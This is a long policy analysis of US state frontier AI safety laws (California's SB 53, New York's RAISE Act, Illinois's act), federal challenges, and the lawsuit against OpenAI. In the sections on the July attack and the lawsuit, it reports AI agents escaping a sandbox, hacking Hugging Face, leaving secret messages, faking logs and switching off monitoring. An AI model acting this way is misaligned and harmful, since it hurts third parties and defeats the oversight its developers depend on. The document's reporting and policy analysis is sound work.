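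In the autumn, California accepted its award for building networks. It disputed the administration's conditions, but the dispute Neenan (2026) describes in *California Accepts BEAD Funding, But Disputes Trump White House Conditions* was about net neutrality and rules on which phone companies must serve every customer, not AI.

The missing list may have helped the administration, because a state can hardly sue over money that officials have not yet refused it, so the threat could remain without a judge ruling on it. But the uncertainty also weakened the threat, because legislators could not know which provisions of an AI bill would put their state's money at risk.

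### The lawsuits xAI started

By December 2026 the Justice Department had supported at least two court challenges to state AI laws, and xAI had started both.

xAI sued Colorado on 9 April 2026, according to Barnes & Thornburg's *DOJ Intervenes in Lawsuit Challenging Colorado's Algorithmic Discrimination Law*. The law, due to take effect on 30 June, required companies that make or use certain AI systems to take reasonable care to prevent discrimination. On 24 April the Justice Department filed its own complaint and asked the court to block the law. PPC Land's *U.S. joins xAI's fight against Colorado's AI bias law* (2026) described this as the first time the federal government had directly joined a case against a state AI law.

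The government's complaint relied on the Constitution's guarantee of equal protection. The Justice Department objected that Colorado required companies to prevent unintended differences in how their products affected people of different races or sexes, while exempting some discrimination meant to promote diversity. David Sacks, Trump's AI adviser, said "AI models should not be required to alter truthful output to comply with DEI" (diversity, equity and inclusion), according to Axios' *Justice Department joins xAI challenge to Colorado AI law* (2026).

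The order had suggested two grounds for challenging state laws, and equal protection was not one of them. The case was therefore a poor test of the forecasts about the commerce clause, and it posed little danger to SB 53 or the RAISE Act, which do not deal with race or sex. A federal victory would have shown that the Justice Department can defeat a state AI law, but its reasoning would not have applied to a law about catastrophic risk.

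xAI soon got some relief without a ruling. Colorado agreed not to enforce the law against the company until the court had decided whether to suspend it, and xAI agreed not to request a suspension until the state had finished writing its detailed rules, according to Jenner & Block's *DOJ Joins xAI in Lawsuit Challenging Colorado AI Act*. Other companies still had to work out whether they would have to comply.

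Federal pressure would not fully explain any retreat by Colorado. Governor Jared Polis had criticised the law although he signed it, and he wanted so much to be rid of it that he supported federal preemption of state AI laws. The Miami Herald (2026) reported that when the Justice Department joined the case, people in Colorado already expected a reform bill within days.

The second case was xAI's challenge to Minnesota's ban on tools that generate fake nude images. In August 2026, according to Raw Story's *Trump DOJ sides with Elon Musk in fight against nudify ban* (2026), the Justice Department filed a statement of interest, which lets the government give a court its opinion without joining the lawsuit. Two weeks later, the judge refused to suspend the ban, mainly because xAI had delayed suing, so the ruling reveals little about the strength of the government's arguments. The filing gives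 some support to Bullock's warning that the order's exemptions would not restrain the Justice Department, because Minnesota's ban, though it protects adults as well as children, is close to the kind of law the White House had told its own drafters to spare.

No lawsuit against SB 53, the RAISE Act or the Illinois act was publicly known by early December 2026. Large frontier developers have the clearest right to challenge SB 53, but several of them had publicly welcomed or at least accepted it. New York's RAISE Act does not take effect until January 2027, so companies may see no reason to sue over it yet.

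The prediction that the order would "hit a brick wall in the courts" has not yet been tested. Most of the order's legal theories have not come before a judge, largely because the agencies have not taken the steps that states could challenge.

The task force lasted less than a year as a separate unit. In November the Justice Department announced a Super Intelligence Task Force, named after a September order told agencies to call AI "super intelligence". It will absorb the unit that sues states (Stanciuc, 2026, *US Justice Department sets up AI task force*). The old task force's "sole responsibility" was to challenge state AI laws (Justice Department, 2026, *Artificial Intelligence Litigation Task Force*). The new one also deals with fraud, criminal gangs and foreign governments. This could mean that suing states has become less important, or that the lawyers doing it will have more support.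 The department did not disclose the new unit's budget or staff numbers.

### Did states slow down?

State legislatures introduced more AI bills in 2026 than in 2025, according to Future of Privacy Forum figures in The News International's *States press ahead with AI laws despite Trump's warning* (2026). S&P Global reported that states enacted 145 AI-related laws in 2025, over 50% more than in 2024.

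The states with frontier laws did not back down either. Hochul signed the RAISE Act about a week after Trump signed his order, and Illinois passed its own frontier law the next summer. New York did weaken its bill, but Hochul had proposed the weaker text before Trump signed the order. The leaked draft of the order may have influenced her, though the industry had already asked for the same changes.

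States did become more cautious about some kinds of AI law. Levy (2026), in *Trump tried to block state AI regulations*, found that legislators had moved from broad bills, including attempts to hold developers responsible for biased systems, to narrower ones. He wrote that the earlier bills failed because governors thought they were too hard on the industry. Some of those governors' vetoes came before Trump's order, so the order cannot have caused the whole change.

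California, New York and Illinois did not give up their laws, contrary to the expectation that states would. Bullock's forecast is harder to judge because it was about states that needed the broadband money more. The number of bills introduced nationally could rise even if it fell in those states, and it does not show how many legislators weakened a bill or decided not to write one. A fair test would compare AI bills in states that depend heavily on the money with those in similar states that do not, before and after the order.

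## SB 53 in its first year

The Trump administration never challenged SB 53 in court, so the law has applied since 1 January 2026. Some critics expected it to be toothless, and most of the evidence on that prediction from the first eleven months concerns OpenAI. A watchdog group twice accused OpenAI of breaking the law, OpenAI's AI agents hacked another company in July, and California sued OpenAI in November.

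### Frameworks and reports

OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and xAI had all published safety frameworks before SB 53 took effect in January, so the law changed the legal status of these documents more than their number. A large frontier developer that ignored its own framework could now be fined, where previously it had risked little more than embarrassment.

In December 2025, Anthropic published a compliance framework for SB 53 and kept its older, voluntary Responsible Scaling Policy as a separate document. SB 53 requires a company to follow the framework it publishes under the law, so a promise made only in a voluntary policy may be harder to enforce. Anthropic still cannot legally mislead people in either document about how it manages catastrophic risk.

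Anyone can check whether a framework exists, but its completeness is much harder to judge because the law lists ten subjects without specifying how much detail each needs and assigns no outside body to review the framework. In November 2026, *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026), a Carnegie Endowment study, listed the level of detail among the choices California still had to make. State lawmakers told Mission Local, a San Francisco news site, that it was "unclear" whether AI companies were following state law.

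Americans for Responsible Innovation had warned that a company could promise "essentially nothing" in its framework. At least one company, OpenAI, made commitments specific enough for outsiders to accuse it of breaking them.

### The complaint about GPT-5.3-Codex

The first public accusation of a violation came within six weeks of the law taking effect. On 5 February OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a model for writing software, and rated it "High" for cybersecurity risk, a level none of its earlier models had reached. The Midas Project, a nonprofit that monitors AI companies, pointed out that OpenAI's framework called for safeguards at that level against misalignment, in which a model pursues goals its developer did not intend. The group alleged that OpenAI had released the model without those safeguards. If so, the company had broken its own framework, which SB 53 forbids.

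OpenAI replied that the framework's wording was ambiguous. OpenAI read it as requiring those safeguards only for models that could also work on their own for long periods, and its tests had not found that ability in GPT-5.3-Codex. The company told Fortune that it was confident it had complied with SB 53. The attorney general's office would neither confirm nor deny that it was investigating.

The dispute depended on how to read a framework that OpenAI had written and could rewrite. A company with a loosely worded framework can defend itself by choosing the reading that suits it, and only a court can overrule that choice. The annual audit that legislators removed from the bill in 2025 was meant to address this problem, but it would have started too late to settle this dispute.

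Critics had predicted that the state would not act even when outsiders documented a breach. The February case fits that prediction only loosely, because the breach was alleged but not proved, and if the state were investigating confidentially, outsiders would not know.

The Midas Project made a second accusation in September, after OpenAI released its Astra models. The group said that OpenAI had committed to publishing risk assessments, including for the danger of losing control of a model, and had not done so (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI may have violated California's AI safety law with latest model releases*). It is easier to prove that a company did not publish a document than that it lacked a safeguard. Failing to publish the assessments could also break two of SB 53's rules, since large developers must follow their frameworks and must summarise their assessments of catastrophic risk when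 they release a new frontier model.

If the second accusation is right, it is also evidence against Anthropic's prediction that the law would stop competition from eroding disclosure. One company's lapse would not refute that prediction, but OpenAI's would carry more weight than most because it is one of the largest developers the law covers.

### Why the July attack fell outside the reporting rule

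On 21 July OpenAI announced that its AI agents had escaped from a testing environment and hacked Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. The environment was a sandbox, which is supposed to have no access to outside systems. Boone (2026) reports in *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* that the agents used stolen credentials and a previously unknown software flaw. The attack lasted about two and a half days. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, found that about 700 agents had taken part. It also found that agents had left one another secret messages and faked parts of their activity logs.

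*California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026) reported that the state said the attack did not meet SB 53's reporting threshold. Many people would expect a law on frontier AI safety to require a report of such an event, but the state's conclusion follows from how the statute defines a critical safety incident.

SB 53 requires developers to report four kinds of incident. One is the theft or alteration of a model's weights, but only if it leads to death or bodily injury. The agents broke into Hugging Face's servers, but nobody is known to have been hurt.

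Harm from a catastrophic risk also counts. The agents' actions fit the law's description of such a risk in two ways, by carrying out a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight and by evading their developer's control. But the definition requires more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, and no public account of the attack describes harm near that scale.

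Losing control of a model is the most natural description of what happened in July. Here too the law requires death or bodily injury.

The state's conclusion is easy to defend on the first three kinds of incident but open to dispute on the fourth. That kind covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, and it does not require any injury. Faked activity logs seem to fit. The law exempts tests designed to provoke such deception, but a test of hacking skill is not designed to do that, so the exemption probably does not apply. The deception must also show a materially higher catastrophic risk. OpenAI could argue that a break-in at a software platform reveals little about the chance of 50 deaths. A critic could answer that hundreds of agents had just shown they could escape, coordinate and hide it.

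A later disclosure may fit the fourth kind better. In early October, Boone reports, OpenAI said it had discovered that agents it used internally could suppress monitoring alerts and switch monitoring off. Those agents were in ordinary use, so the exception for tests would not apply. Reports are confidential, so it is not known whether OpenAI filed one.

SB 53's other duties still applied in July, and they also cover models used internally. The claim that SB 53 "didn't cover" the attack is true of incident reporting, but OpenAI could still have broken the law if it ignored its framework before the agents escaped.

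### OpenAI asks for a stronger law

A month after the attack, OpenAI asked California legislators to amend SB 53 "to expand safeguards" (Chen, 2026, *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws*). A year earlier, the company had asked the governor to accept the European Union's voluntary code in place of California's own requirements. *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* (Constantin, 2026) describes SB 53 as a law the company had opposed.

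The request came too late to have much chance in 2026. News of it appeared on 22 August, and the legislature had to pass bills by the end of that month. Newsom then had until 30 September to sign them, according to WilmerHale's *California Finalizes Next Wave of State AI and Privacy Regulation* (2026). OpenAI could expect some credit for the request even if it produced no law before 2027. A stricter law would also bind OpenAI's competitors, several of whose models had caused incidents too.

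On 18 September, CalMatters' *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (2026) reported that Newsom had responded to alarm about rogue AI incidents with an order reviving parts of SB 1047, the bill he vetoed two years earlier. A governor's order can direct state agencies, but it cannot lower SB 53's reporting threshold, which is set in the statute.

Legislators questioned AI executives at a hearing in late October. *California lawmakers call for 'comprehensive' slate of AI safeguards and regulations* (Leathley, 2026) reported the legislators' demands. In November, Carnegie's researchers still listed the reporting of serious incidents among what California needed to improve.

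### The investigation and the lawsuit

Attorney General Rob Bonta already had some influence over OpenAI because he had allowed it to restructure in 2025 on condition that it made binding security commitments, including an internal committee to review the safety of each model. In early September 2026 he was investigating the attack, according to Shopifreaks' *California attorney general Rob Bonta investigates OpenAI over the Hugging Face hack* (2026), which summarised a Politico report. He said he was also watching whether the AI industry complied with state laws on consumer protection, competition, data security, privacy and civil rights, a list that did not include SB 53.

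At the end of September, Bonta served OpenAI with a subpoena, as his office announced in *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (California Attorney General, 2026). In the lawsuit he filed in San Francisco on 16 November, he accused OpenAI of stonewalling and alleged that it had supplied little beyond public information, blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen messages.

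*Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* (California Attorney General) argues that the attack was foreseeable. Bonta alleges that OpenAI removed safeguards from models it knew to be dangerous, tested them in an environment they could escape from, and missed signs over several weeks that agents were already escaping. OpenAI says it learned of the attack only when Hugging Face told it, days later. The complaint also describes other intrusions, including into foreign government databases of health information and into OpenAI's own systems, where agents gained administrator access.

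SB 53's reporting threshold is high. According to the complaint, OpenAI told Bonta's office that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. If none of these episodes injured anyone, the law's rule on loss of control did not require OpenAI to report any of them.

OpenAI replied that California was singling it out over a problem that every major AI lab had identified. Its spokesman, Drew Pusateri, told the Associated Press that since the attack the company had published technical and independent reports, strengthened its safeguards and created a framework for recognising when agents act against its instructions. The company also said it had cooperated constructively with Bonta's office, which is hard to reconcile with the charge of stonewalling. No court has yet decided whose account is right.

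### Which law California used

Bonta sued under older laws rather than SB 53, so the case is not strong evidence that SB 53 can be enforced effectively. The complaint's caption cites California's unfair competition law (Business and Professions Code section 17200) and its public nuisance law (Civil Code section 3494). *Vinyas's Shortform* (Vinyas, 2026), a LessWrong post, sets out the individual claims, and none of them alleges a violation of SB 53.

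The unfair competition law bans unlawful, unfair and fraudulent business practices. Bonta alleges that OpenAI made misleading statements about safety, that its agents entered other people's systems with stolen or false credentials, and that building such capable models without matching safeguards was unfair. He also argues that OpenAI's practices are a public nuisance, which is something that interferes with the rights or safety of a whole community, because they endanger everyone with an internet-connected device. Californian cities and counties have used the same doctrine against makers of lead paint.

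Section 17200 covers any unlawful business practice, so Bonta could have cited a breach of SB 53 as one ground for his claim under it. The complaint alleges that OpenAI broke its own internal policies, which would violate SB 53 if those policies were part of its published framework. Bonta either chose not to allege a breach of SB 53 or did not yet have the evidence for it. He may still be able to add that claim if OpenAI has to hand over more documents.

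He also had practical reasons to prefer the older laws. SB 53 allows fines of up to $1 million per violation, while the unfair competition law allows up to $2,500. If a court counted each of the 80 losses of control as one violation by each of the two OpenAI entities Bonta sued, the fines would total at most $400,000. But California courts have sometimes counted every person a company misled as a separate violation, which could produce an enormous sum for a product with millions of users. Bonta is also asking the court to order OpenAI to change its practices and give up the profits from them. Those orders could matter far more to a company of OpenAI's size than any fine.

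A group of nonprofits including Public Citizen also used the unfair competition law, suing OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceX (which owns xAI) four days before Bonta's suit. Their complaint, Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026), lists incidents at several companies, including a false report that an AI agent sent to the Philadelphia police. The nonprofits could not have sued for fines under SB 53, because only the attorney general can.

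The prediction that SB 53 would have little force was partly right. By early December, no fine or lawsuit under the law was publicly known, its reporting rule had not applied to the year's most serious incident, and the attorney general had used other laws when he went to court. Americans for Responsible Innovation had expected the state to act only in "fairly egregious cases" after press reports or tips. The July attack was egregious, and the state did not need to detect it because OpenAI announced it.

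But California could still sue, and SB 53 may yet contribute to the case. Transformer had suggested in 2025 that courts could judge companies by their published frameworks, and much of Bonta's case compares what OpenAI told the public with what it did. The complaint's introduction does not attribute OpenAI's assurances to documents that SB 53 required. OpenAI had been making safety promises for years, so Bonta could probably have made the same argument without the law.

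Vinyas noted that the changes Bonta wants the court to order are not very specific. Garrett Baker, a reader, thought the case would move too slowly to have any effect unless Bonta asked for an injunction before trial. OpenAI could release several more generations of models before a verdict.

### Can the state check what companies say?

Carnegie's study is the most detailed account of what California still has to decide. It describes SB 53 as a way out of a dilemma in which legislators who act too early may lock in bad rules and those who wait may leave people exposed to serious risks. It predicts, as Thomas Woodside did in 2025, that SB 53's disclosures will give legislators the evidence for better laws.

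SB 53's first year looks slightly better judged by that aim than by its enforcement record. The public learned a lot in 2026 about how AI agents escape their developers' control, but most of it came from OpenAI's announcements, METR's investigation and Bonta's subpoena. The July attack became public even though SB 53 didn't require a report of it. Nobody outside the state government can yet judge what the law's confidential reports have added.

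According to the study, the law's usefulness will depend on decisions such as which companies it should cover, how detailed frameworks must be, and how officials should sort the incident information they receive. The study also recommends that California increase the number of people and organisations able to evaluate AI models, and that the state prepare for AI systems that carry out AI research by themselves. The researchers expect the law to be only a first step. They did not audit individual companies, so the study is not evidence that any of them complied.

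Several people who worked on the study also had a stake in the law's reputation. Scott Singer, the lead writer, and Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar had helped write the 2025 report for Newsom that introduced "trust but verify". By the time the study came out, Cuéllar was working at Anthropic, and Dean Ball, a member of the study's advisory group, had joined OpenAI. Michael Chen, another of the study's writers, had moved to the state office that receives incident reports. They know the subject unusually well but were unlikely to conclude that the whole approach was a mistake, which makes their criticism of incident reporting more convincing.

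Bonta's office has also been adding staff expertise through what he calls an "AI oversight, accountability and regulation program", according to The Standard's *California builds AI oversight unit and presses on xAI investigation*. When he described the program's purpose, he talked mainly about chatbots that harm children. Investigating whether a developer followed its framework takes different skills, and SB 53 does not entitle his office to see an unredacted framework on request.

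### Would SB 1047 have covered the attack?

Senator Scott Wiener, who wrote both bills, thinks Newsom signed the wrong one. He told Mission Local that the July attack "would have been covered by SB 1047" in "multiple" ways. SB 1047 would have been in force for more than a year by then. Its final text supports Wiener on reporting, but much less clearly on prevention.

| SB 1047 provision | Would it have applied in July 2026? |
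|---|---|
| Coverage: more than 10^26 operations and $100 million in computing | Very probably, though OpenAI has not published the figures for its experimental models |
| Written safety protocol, protection against misuse and ability to shut the model down | Yes, from before training began |
| Risk assessment, and ban on models with an unreasonable risk of critical harm | Doubtful, because of an exception for testing |
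| Incident report within 72 hours | Probably |
| Yearly outside audit | Yes, but the first audit might have come after July |
| Fines | Only if OpenAI broke one of its duties and this led to harm or an imminent threat |

Wiener's best argument is about incident reporting. SB 1047 would have required developers to report a model that acted on its own without a user's request, or a serious failure of their controls, even if no one was injured. Both descriptions fit the attack, and they are probably the different ways of applying the bill that Wiener had in mind.

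Under SB 1047, an event counted only if it demonstrably raised the risk of a critical harm, such as a disastrous attack on infrastructure. OpenAI's one good argument would have been that Hugging Face is not infrastructure of that kind. But the bill required only an increased risk, not the harm itself, and an attack in which hundreds of agents escaped and broke into a company through an unknown flaw is strong evidence that the same models could do worse elsewhere.

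SB 1047's 72-hour deadline might also have mattered, because the clock could start before a developer was certain that an incident had happened. If Bonta is right that OpenAI missed warning signs for weeks, the state could have argued that OpenAI should have reported the first escapes before the attack on Hugging Face began. This is the most plausible way SB 1047 could have prevented the attack, but it depends on unproven allegations.

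SB 1047's ban on dangerous models would probably not have helped. It covered releasing a model or using it for anything other than training and "reasonable evaluation", and OpenAI's agents were in an internal test. Wiener could argue that it is not reasonable to remove a model's safeguards and test it in a poorly isolated sandbox, but a court would have had to accept that the exception depends on how carefully the developer ran the test.

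The shutdown requirement would have ensured that OpenAI could stop its agents, but the company did not know they needed to be stopped until Hugging Face contacted it.

For a model that cost $100 million to train, SB 1047's maximum fine for a first violation would have been ten times SB 53's. To fine OpenAI under SB 1047, the attorney general would have had to show that the company had broken a duty, for example by not following its safety protocol. He could have demanded the full protocol, which would have avoided at least part of his dispute with OpenAI over redacted documents.

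Newsom had rejected SB 1047 partly because it ignored smaller models and might give the public a false sense of security. The July attack does not support the first objection, since it came from experimental models at one of the largest developers. The second objection is harder to dismiss, because OpenAI had a safety framework, public promises and a sandbox in July, and none of them stopped its agents. A protocol written for SB 1047 could have failed in the same way. Wiener claimed that the bill would have covered the attack. That is probably right if it means that OpenAI would have had to report it, but nobody can test whether the bill would have prevented it.

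### Did AI companies leave California?

In 2024, opponents of SB 1047 predicted that it would drive AI companies, engineers and new models out of California. The Chamber of Progress made a similar forecast about SB 53 in 2025. Eleven months after SB 53 took effect, there is little sign that this has happened.

OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta still had their headquarters in California in 2026. Attorney General Bonta's complaint describes the state as "home to many of the companies at the forefront of AI research and development".

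SpaceX, which has its headquarters in Texas, became a frontier developer when it took over xAI. Elon Musk announced SpaceX's move from California in July 2024, while the legislature was still debating SB 1047, but the reason he gave was a state law about what schools must tell parents about their children's gender identity. SpaceX's location outside California is therefore not enough alone to count as evidence for the forecast.

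Investors did not avoid California's developers either. Anthropic announced a $30 billion funding round in February 2026, about six weeks after SB 53 took effect, and OpenAI announced $110 billion in new investment later that month. These figures are stronger evidence about investors' reaction to the law than about where the work takes place, because a company can raise money in San Francisco and spend much of it on data centres in Texas.

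Representative Zoe Lofgren had worried that companies would withhold new models from Californians. While SB 53 was in force, OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex in February and its Astra models in September. Both releases led to complaints that the company had broken the law. OpenAI evidently thought releasing a model in California was worth the risk of a fine.

In 2024 OpenAI predicted that SB 1047 would drive engineers away, but in August 2026 it was asking California for a stricter law than SB 53. The company may have been trying to repair its reputation, but it would hardly have asked for more regulation if it had seen its engineers leaving because of SB 53.

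The Chamber of Progress's forecast has not come true so far. This outcome is a weak test of the older and better-known predictions about SB 1047, because SB 53 costs companies much less. Most of the documents it requires already existed. A developer that would have left to avoid SB 1047's audits and larger fines had no comparable reason to leave over SB 53.

Moving would also have achieved little, since SB 53 applies to developers wherever their offices are. To escape the law, a company would have had to stop offering its models in California, and even that might not have been enough. The fact that companies stayed therefore does not show that they found the law painless.

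The AI boom could also hide some losses, and less than a year is a short time for a company to move its researchers. A better test would be where new frontier developers set up, and whether existing ones open new research offices elsewhere and cite the law as a reason. Illinois's audit requirement may eventually provide evidence of how developers react to a more demanding law, though Illinois has far fewer developers to lose. The predictions that SB 1047 would have driven companies out of California still cannot be tested.

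## Illinois and the question of a patchwork

Many opponents of SB 53 worried more about the laws that might follow it than about SB 53 itself. They expected other states to write their own rules, leaving developers with a patchwork in which each state regulated the same matter differently. Illinois was the third state to pass a frontier AI law, so there is now some evidence on whether they were right.

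### The argument

Dean Ball was among the first to warn about state AI laws. In Hyperdimensional's *What's up with the States?*, he recalled warning in 2024 of a "torrent" of them, of which SB 1047 was the most notable. In 2025, Sam Altman and a16z's Collin McCune warned of 50 different sets of rules. UC Davis Graduate School of Management's *Trump's Proposed National AI Framework Faces Uphill Battle* noted that President Trump's executive order cited the same number and said start-ups would struggle most.

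The Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA) was still arguing against a patchwork of state laws in December 2026. In *CCIA Report Illustrates Expanding State Artificial Intelligence Regulation This Year* (Jones, 2026), it warned that inconsistent definitions, obligations and enforcement can raise costs and make new technology harder to develop. CCIA called for "a consistent national approach", but the announcement did not include an estimate of the costs.

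The argument rests on four claims:

- Many states will regulate frontier developers.
- Their rules will differ so much that obeying one state's law does little to satisfy the next.
- Small firms will find the costs hardest to bear.
- A single large state will end up setting rules for the whole country.

The last claim is hard to reconcile with the second. If every developer follows California's rules everywhere, people in other states may fairly object that they never voted for those rules, but the companies do not face fifty different sets of duties. When two members of Congress complained that the RAISE Act made New York a "de facto national regulator", they were objecting to one state having too much power, which is almost the opposite of a patchwork.

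### What the bill counts measure

People who make the patchwork argument often start with the number of state AI bills. Ball wrote that legislators had introduced more than 1,000 in 2025, and *Divergence and Convergence in AI Regulation* (Dunne, 2026) put the figure at over 1,200.

Consumer Federation of America (2025) counted 219 of these bills that became law and 846 that did not, a success rate of about one in five. Dunne counted almost 150 new laws. The totals differ partly because people disagree about what counts as an AI law, as they did during the moratorium debate.

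California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act were the only laws on frontier models that states enacted in 2025. They made up little more than 1% of the new laws, even by Dunne's lower count.

The bills pending in 2026 were just as varied. Free State Foundation (2026), a free-market think tank, counted 726 in March. It listed, among others, a Hawaii bill on discrimination by algorithms, a Minnesota bill to stop companies from using AI and consumers' data to set prices, and an early version of the Illinois frontier act.

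The R Street Institute, which opposes many state AI laws, sorted the ones it liked least into ten types, only one of which was frontier safety. Its *AI Policy Contagion* described the patchwork as "actually several distinct patchworks". Whether frontier developers face conflicting rules therefore depends on how many states have frontier laws and how much those laws differ, not on the total number of AI bills.

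### What Illinois copied

In February 2026, state senator Mary Edly-Allen introduced a frontier bill, the *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (Illinois General Assembly, 2026). It followed California so closely that it included a plan for ILCompute, a public computing project like California's CalCompute. Representative Daniel Didech's broader bill, the *Artificial Intelligence Public Safety and Child Protection Transparency Act* (Illinois General Assembly), covered large chatbot providers as well as frontier developers and included outside audits.

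The bill that passed, SB 315, kept the frontier rules and the audits but left out ILCompute and the chatbot provisions. The Senate approved it by 52 votes to 5 and the House by 110 to 0. Fortune (2026) reported that Edly-Allen dismissed Trump's threats against states with AI laws. Governor Pritzker signed the bill on 6 July.

The final text, the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, uses California's definitions of a frontier model, a large frontier developer and a catastrophic risk, as well as its list of critical safety incidents. It also requires safety frameworks to cover the same ten subjects as in California. Illinois took the 72-hour reporting deadline from New York, along with the higher fines for repeat violations and the rule that large developers must file a disclosure statement and share the state's administrative costs.

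Illinois legislators generally chose the stricter version where the two older laws differed, according to DLA Piper's *The Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (2026). For example, they included California's whistleblower protections, which New York's act lacks. They also added a small new duty to publish summaries of risk assessments in a machine-readable format.

Most of the act takes effect on 1 January 2027, and only the safety framework and the audit start on 1 January 2028. Dougherty mistakenly gave the later date for the whole law.

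### The first required audits

From 2028, every large frontier developer must hire an independent auditor each year. A company that crosses the $500 million revenue threshold after that gets 90 days before the requirement applies. The auditor must have experience with the technical aspects of frontier safety. Neither the auditor nor the developer may have a financial interest in the other, and the fee cannot depend on the audit's result.

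The auditor may see unredacted documents, though the developer can keep them on its premises and forbid note-taking. The audit report must state whether the developer has "substantially complied" with the rules on frameworks and transparency, explain any material deviations and assess the developer's internal controls. Within 30 days of receiving the report, the developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy.

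The act limits the audit to a single section. The rules on incident reports and whistleblowers are in other sections, so an auditor could give a company a good report in a year when it had failed to report a serious incident. *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, by Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, describes the audit more broadly, as a check of compliance with the act's obligations.

State officials may not see everything the auditor finds, either. DLA Piper pointed out that the act gives them no explicit right to an unredacted report.

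Industry groups objected that the requirement came too early. *Show Your Work* (NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, 2026) reports that NetChoice, CCIA and the Chamber of Progress argued that frontier AI had no certified auditors, established methods or agreed safety standards. TechNet's representative, Ninia Linero, told legislators that auditors would have to make "highly subjective determinations". OpenAI and Anthropic, both TechNet members, supported the bill anyway.

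Illinois asks auditors to check only whether a company followed the law and its own framework, and the profession has until 2028 to prepare. The objection would be stronger if auditors had to decide whether a model was safe. But some judgments will still be subjective. The NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights quoted a promise in one company's framework that "we may also solicit external expert input". No auditor can find a breach of that promise, because the company keeps it whether or not it seeks input.

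Scott Wisor of the Secure AI Project, who helped shape the bill, told Dougherty that a company could do everything in its framework, and have an auditor confirm it, while the model was "still a risky thing to have out in the world".

Even so, the Illinois audits could provide the outside check that critics said California's law lacked. If a developer publishes the same framework in all three states, an auditor will check it from 2028, and the attorneys general of California and New York can read the published findings. If the auditor reports a serious breach, each state could use the report as a starting point for its own case.

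### The three laws compared

| | California | New York, as amended | Illinois |
|---|---|---|---|
| Models covered | Over 10^26 operations | Over 10^26 operations | Over 10^26 operations |
| Heaviest duties | Revenue over $500 million | Revenue over $500 million | Revenue over $500 million |
| Safety framework required | Since 1 January 2026 | From 1 January 2027 | From 1 January 2028 |
| Incident deadline | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
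| Yearly outside audit | No | No | From 2028 |
| Special whistleblower rules | Yes | No | Yes |
| Disclosure statement | No | Every two years | Every year |
| Maximum fine, first and later violations | $1 million and $1 million | $1 million and $3 million | $1 million and $3 million |
| Who can sue for these fines | Attorney general | Attorney general | Attorney general |
| Law takes effect | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | 1 January 2027 |

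Some published comparisons make the laws look more different than they are. Levi and colleagues wrote that New York covers only models with computing costs above $100 million and uses a threshold of 100 casualties. Both figures come from the bill New York's legislature passed in 2025 and were removed by the March 2026 amendment. Dougherty reported that New York requires one audit when a developer first qualifies, but the final act requires none. Latham & Watkins correctly wrote that Illinois's audit requirement has "no analog in California or New York law".

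The three laws take the same basic approach. In AEI's *Regulating the Frontier*, published in October 2026, John Bailey called mandatory transparency the right starting point for a technology that "changes faster than prescriptive rules can track". Bailey had predicted in 2024 that the veto of SB 1047 could lead to more pragmatic rules, so he was judging laws of the kind he had hoped for, but his description is accurate. None of the three laws specifies how safe a model must be, so they avoid the subject on which they could most easily have conflicted.

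### One incident in three states

Suppose that at 9 a.m. on Monday 1 March 2027 a large developer's safety team finds good evidence that a model the company uses internally has been switching off its monitoring and faking logs to hide this. Nobody has been hurt, but the team concludes that the deception shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. All three laws require the company to report it.

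| State | Who must receive the report | Deadline |
|---|---|---|
| New York | The AI office in the Department of Financial Services | 9 a.m. on Thursday 4 March |
| Illinois | The state's emergency management agency and the attorney general | 9 a.m. on Thursday 4 March |
| California | The Office of Emergency Services | Tuesday 16 March |

Illinois asks for the date of the incident, the reasons it qualifies and a short description in plain language. Because the three states define these incidents the same way, the company could probably write one report and send it to all four offices by Thursday. If it told nobody, it would risk fines for a first violation of up to $1 million in each state, or $3 million in total.

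If the incident posed an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the California and Illinois laws would also require the company to warn a suitable authority, such as the police, by 9 a.m. on Tuesday 2 March.

The deadlines can also start at different times. If a company had good reason to believe on Monday that an incident had happened but did not confirm it until Friday, its New York and Illinois reports would be due on Thursday. The company could argue that California's 15 days began only on Friday. A company can avoid the problem by following the stricter rule, and Illinois lets it correct its report later.

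With three laws, this company therefore has to send a few more emails and meet an earlier deadline. Complying with one state's law would not make it break another's.

The states could differ more seriously in how their officials interpret the same words. California decided that the July 2026 attack by OpenAI's agents did not have to be reported, although the rule on deceptive models arguably covered it. Officials in New York and Illinois will apply almost identical wording from 2027, and they could decide that a similar attack must be reported. New York can also require additional information by regulation, without a new law.

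### Frontier bills in other states

No fourth state had joined California, New York and Illinois by the time of Bailey's October report. If each state's law encouraged others to follow, as McCune predicted, the effect has been slow.

A Republican, Sarah Lightner, sponsored Michigan's bill (Carnegie Endowment, 2025), which shows that interest is not limited to Democrats. The bill would require outside audits, but CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* found that it was not close to final approval in June 2026. A Massachusetts bill, also at an earlier stage, would only make developers disclose whether they use outside evaluators, as California's law does. New Jersey legislators were considering a bill to make companies test AI systems for safety and report the results to the state.

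CSIS, a Washington think tank, compared six state frontier bills, including SB 1047, and concluded that the strictest had failed while more modest ones had become law. None of the newer bills in California, New York, Illinois or Michigan included SB 1047's shutdown requirement. That weakens the prediction that states would pass very different laws. Legislators could have tried other approaches, such as licensing developers, but the bills they passed mostly copied what large companies had already agreed to do.

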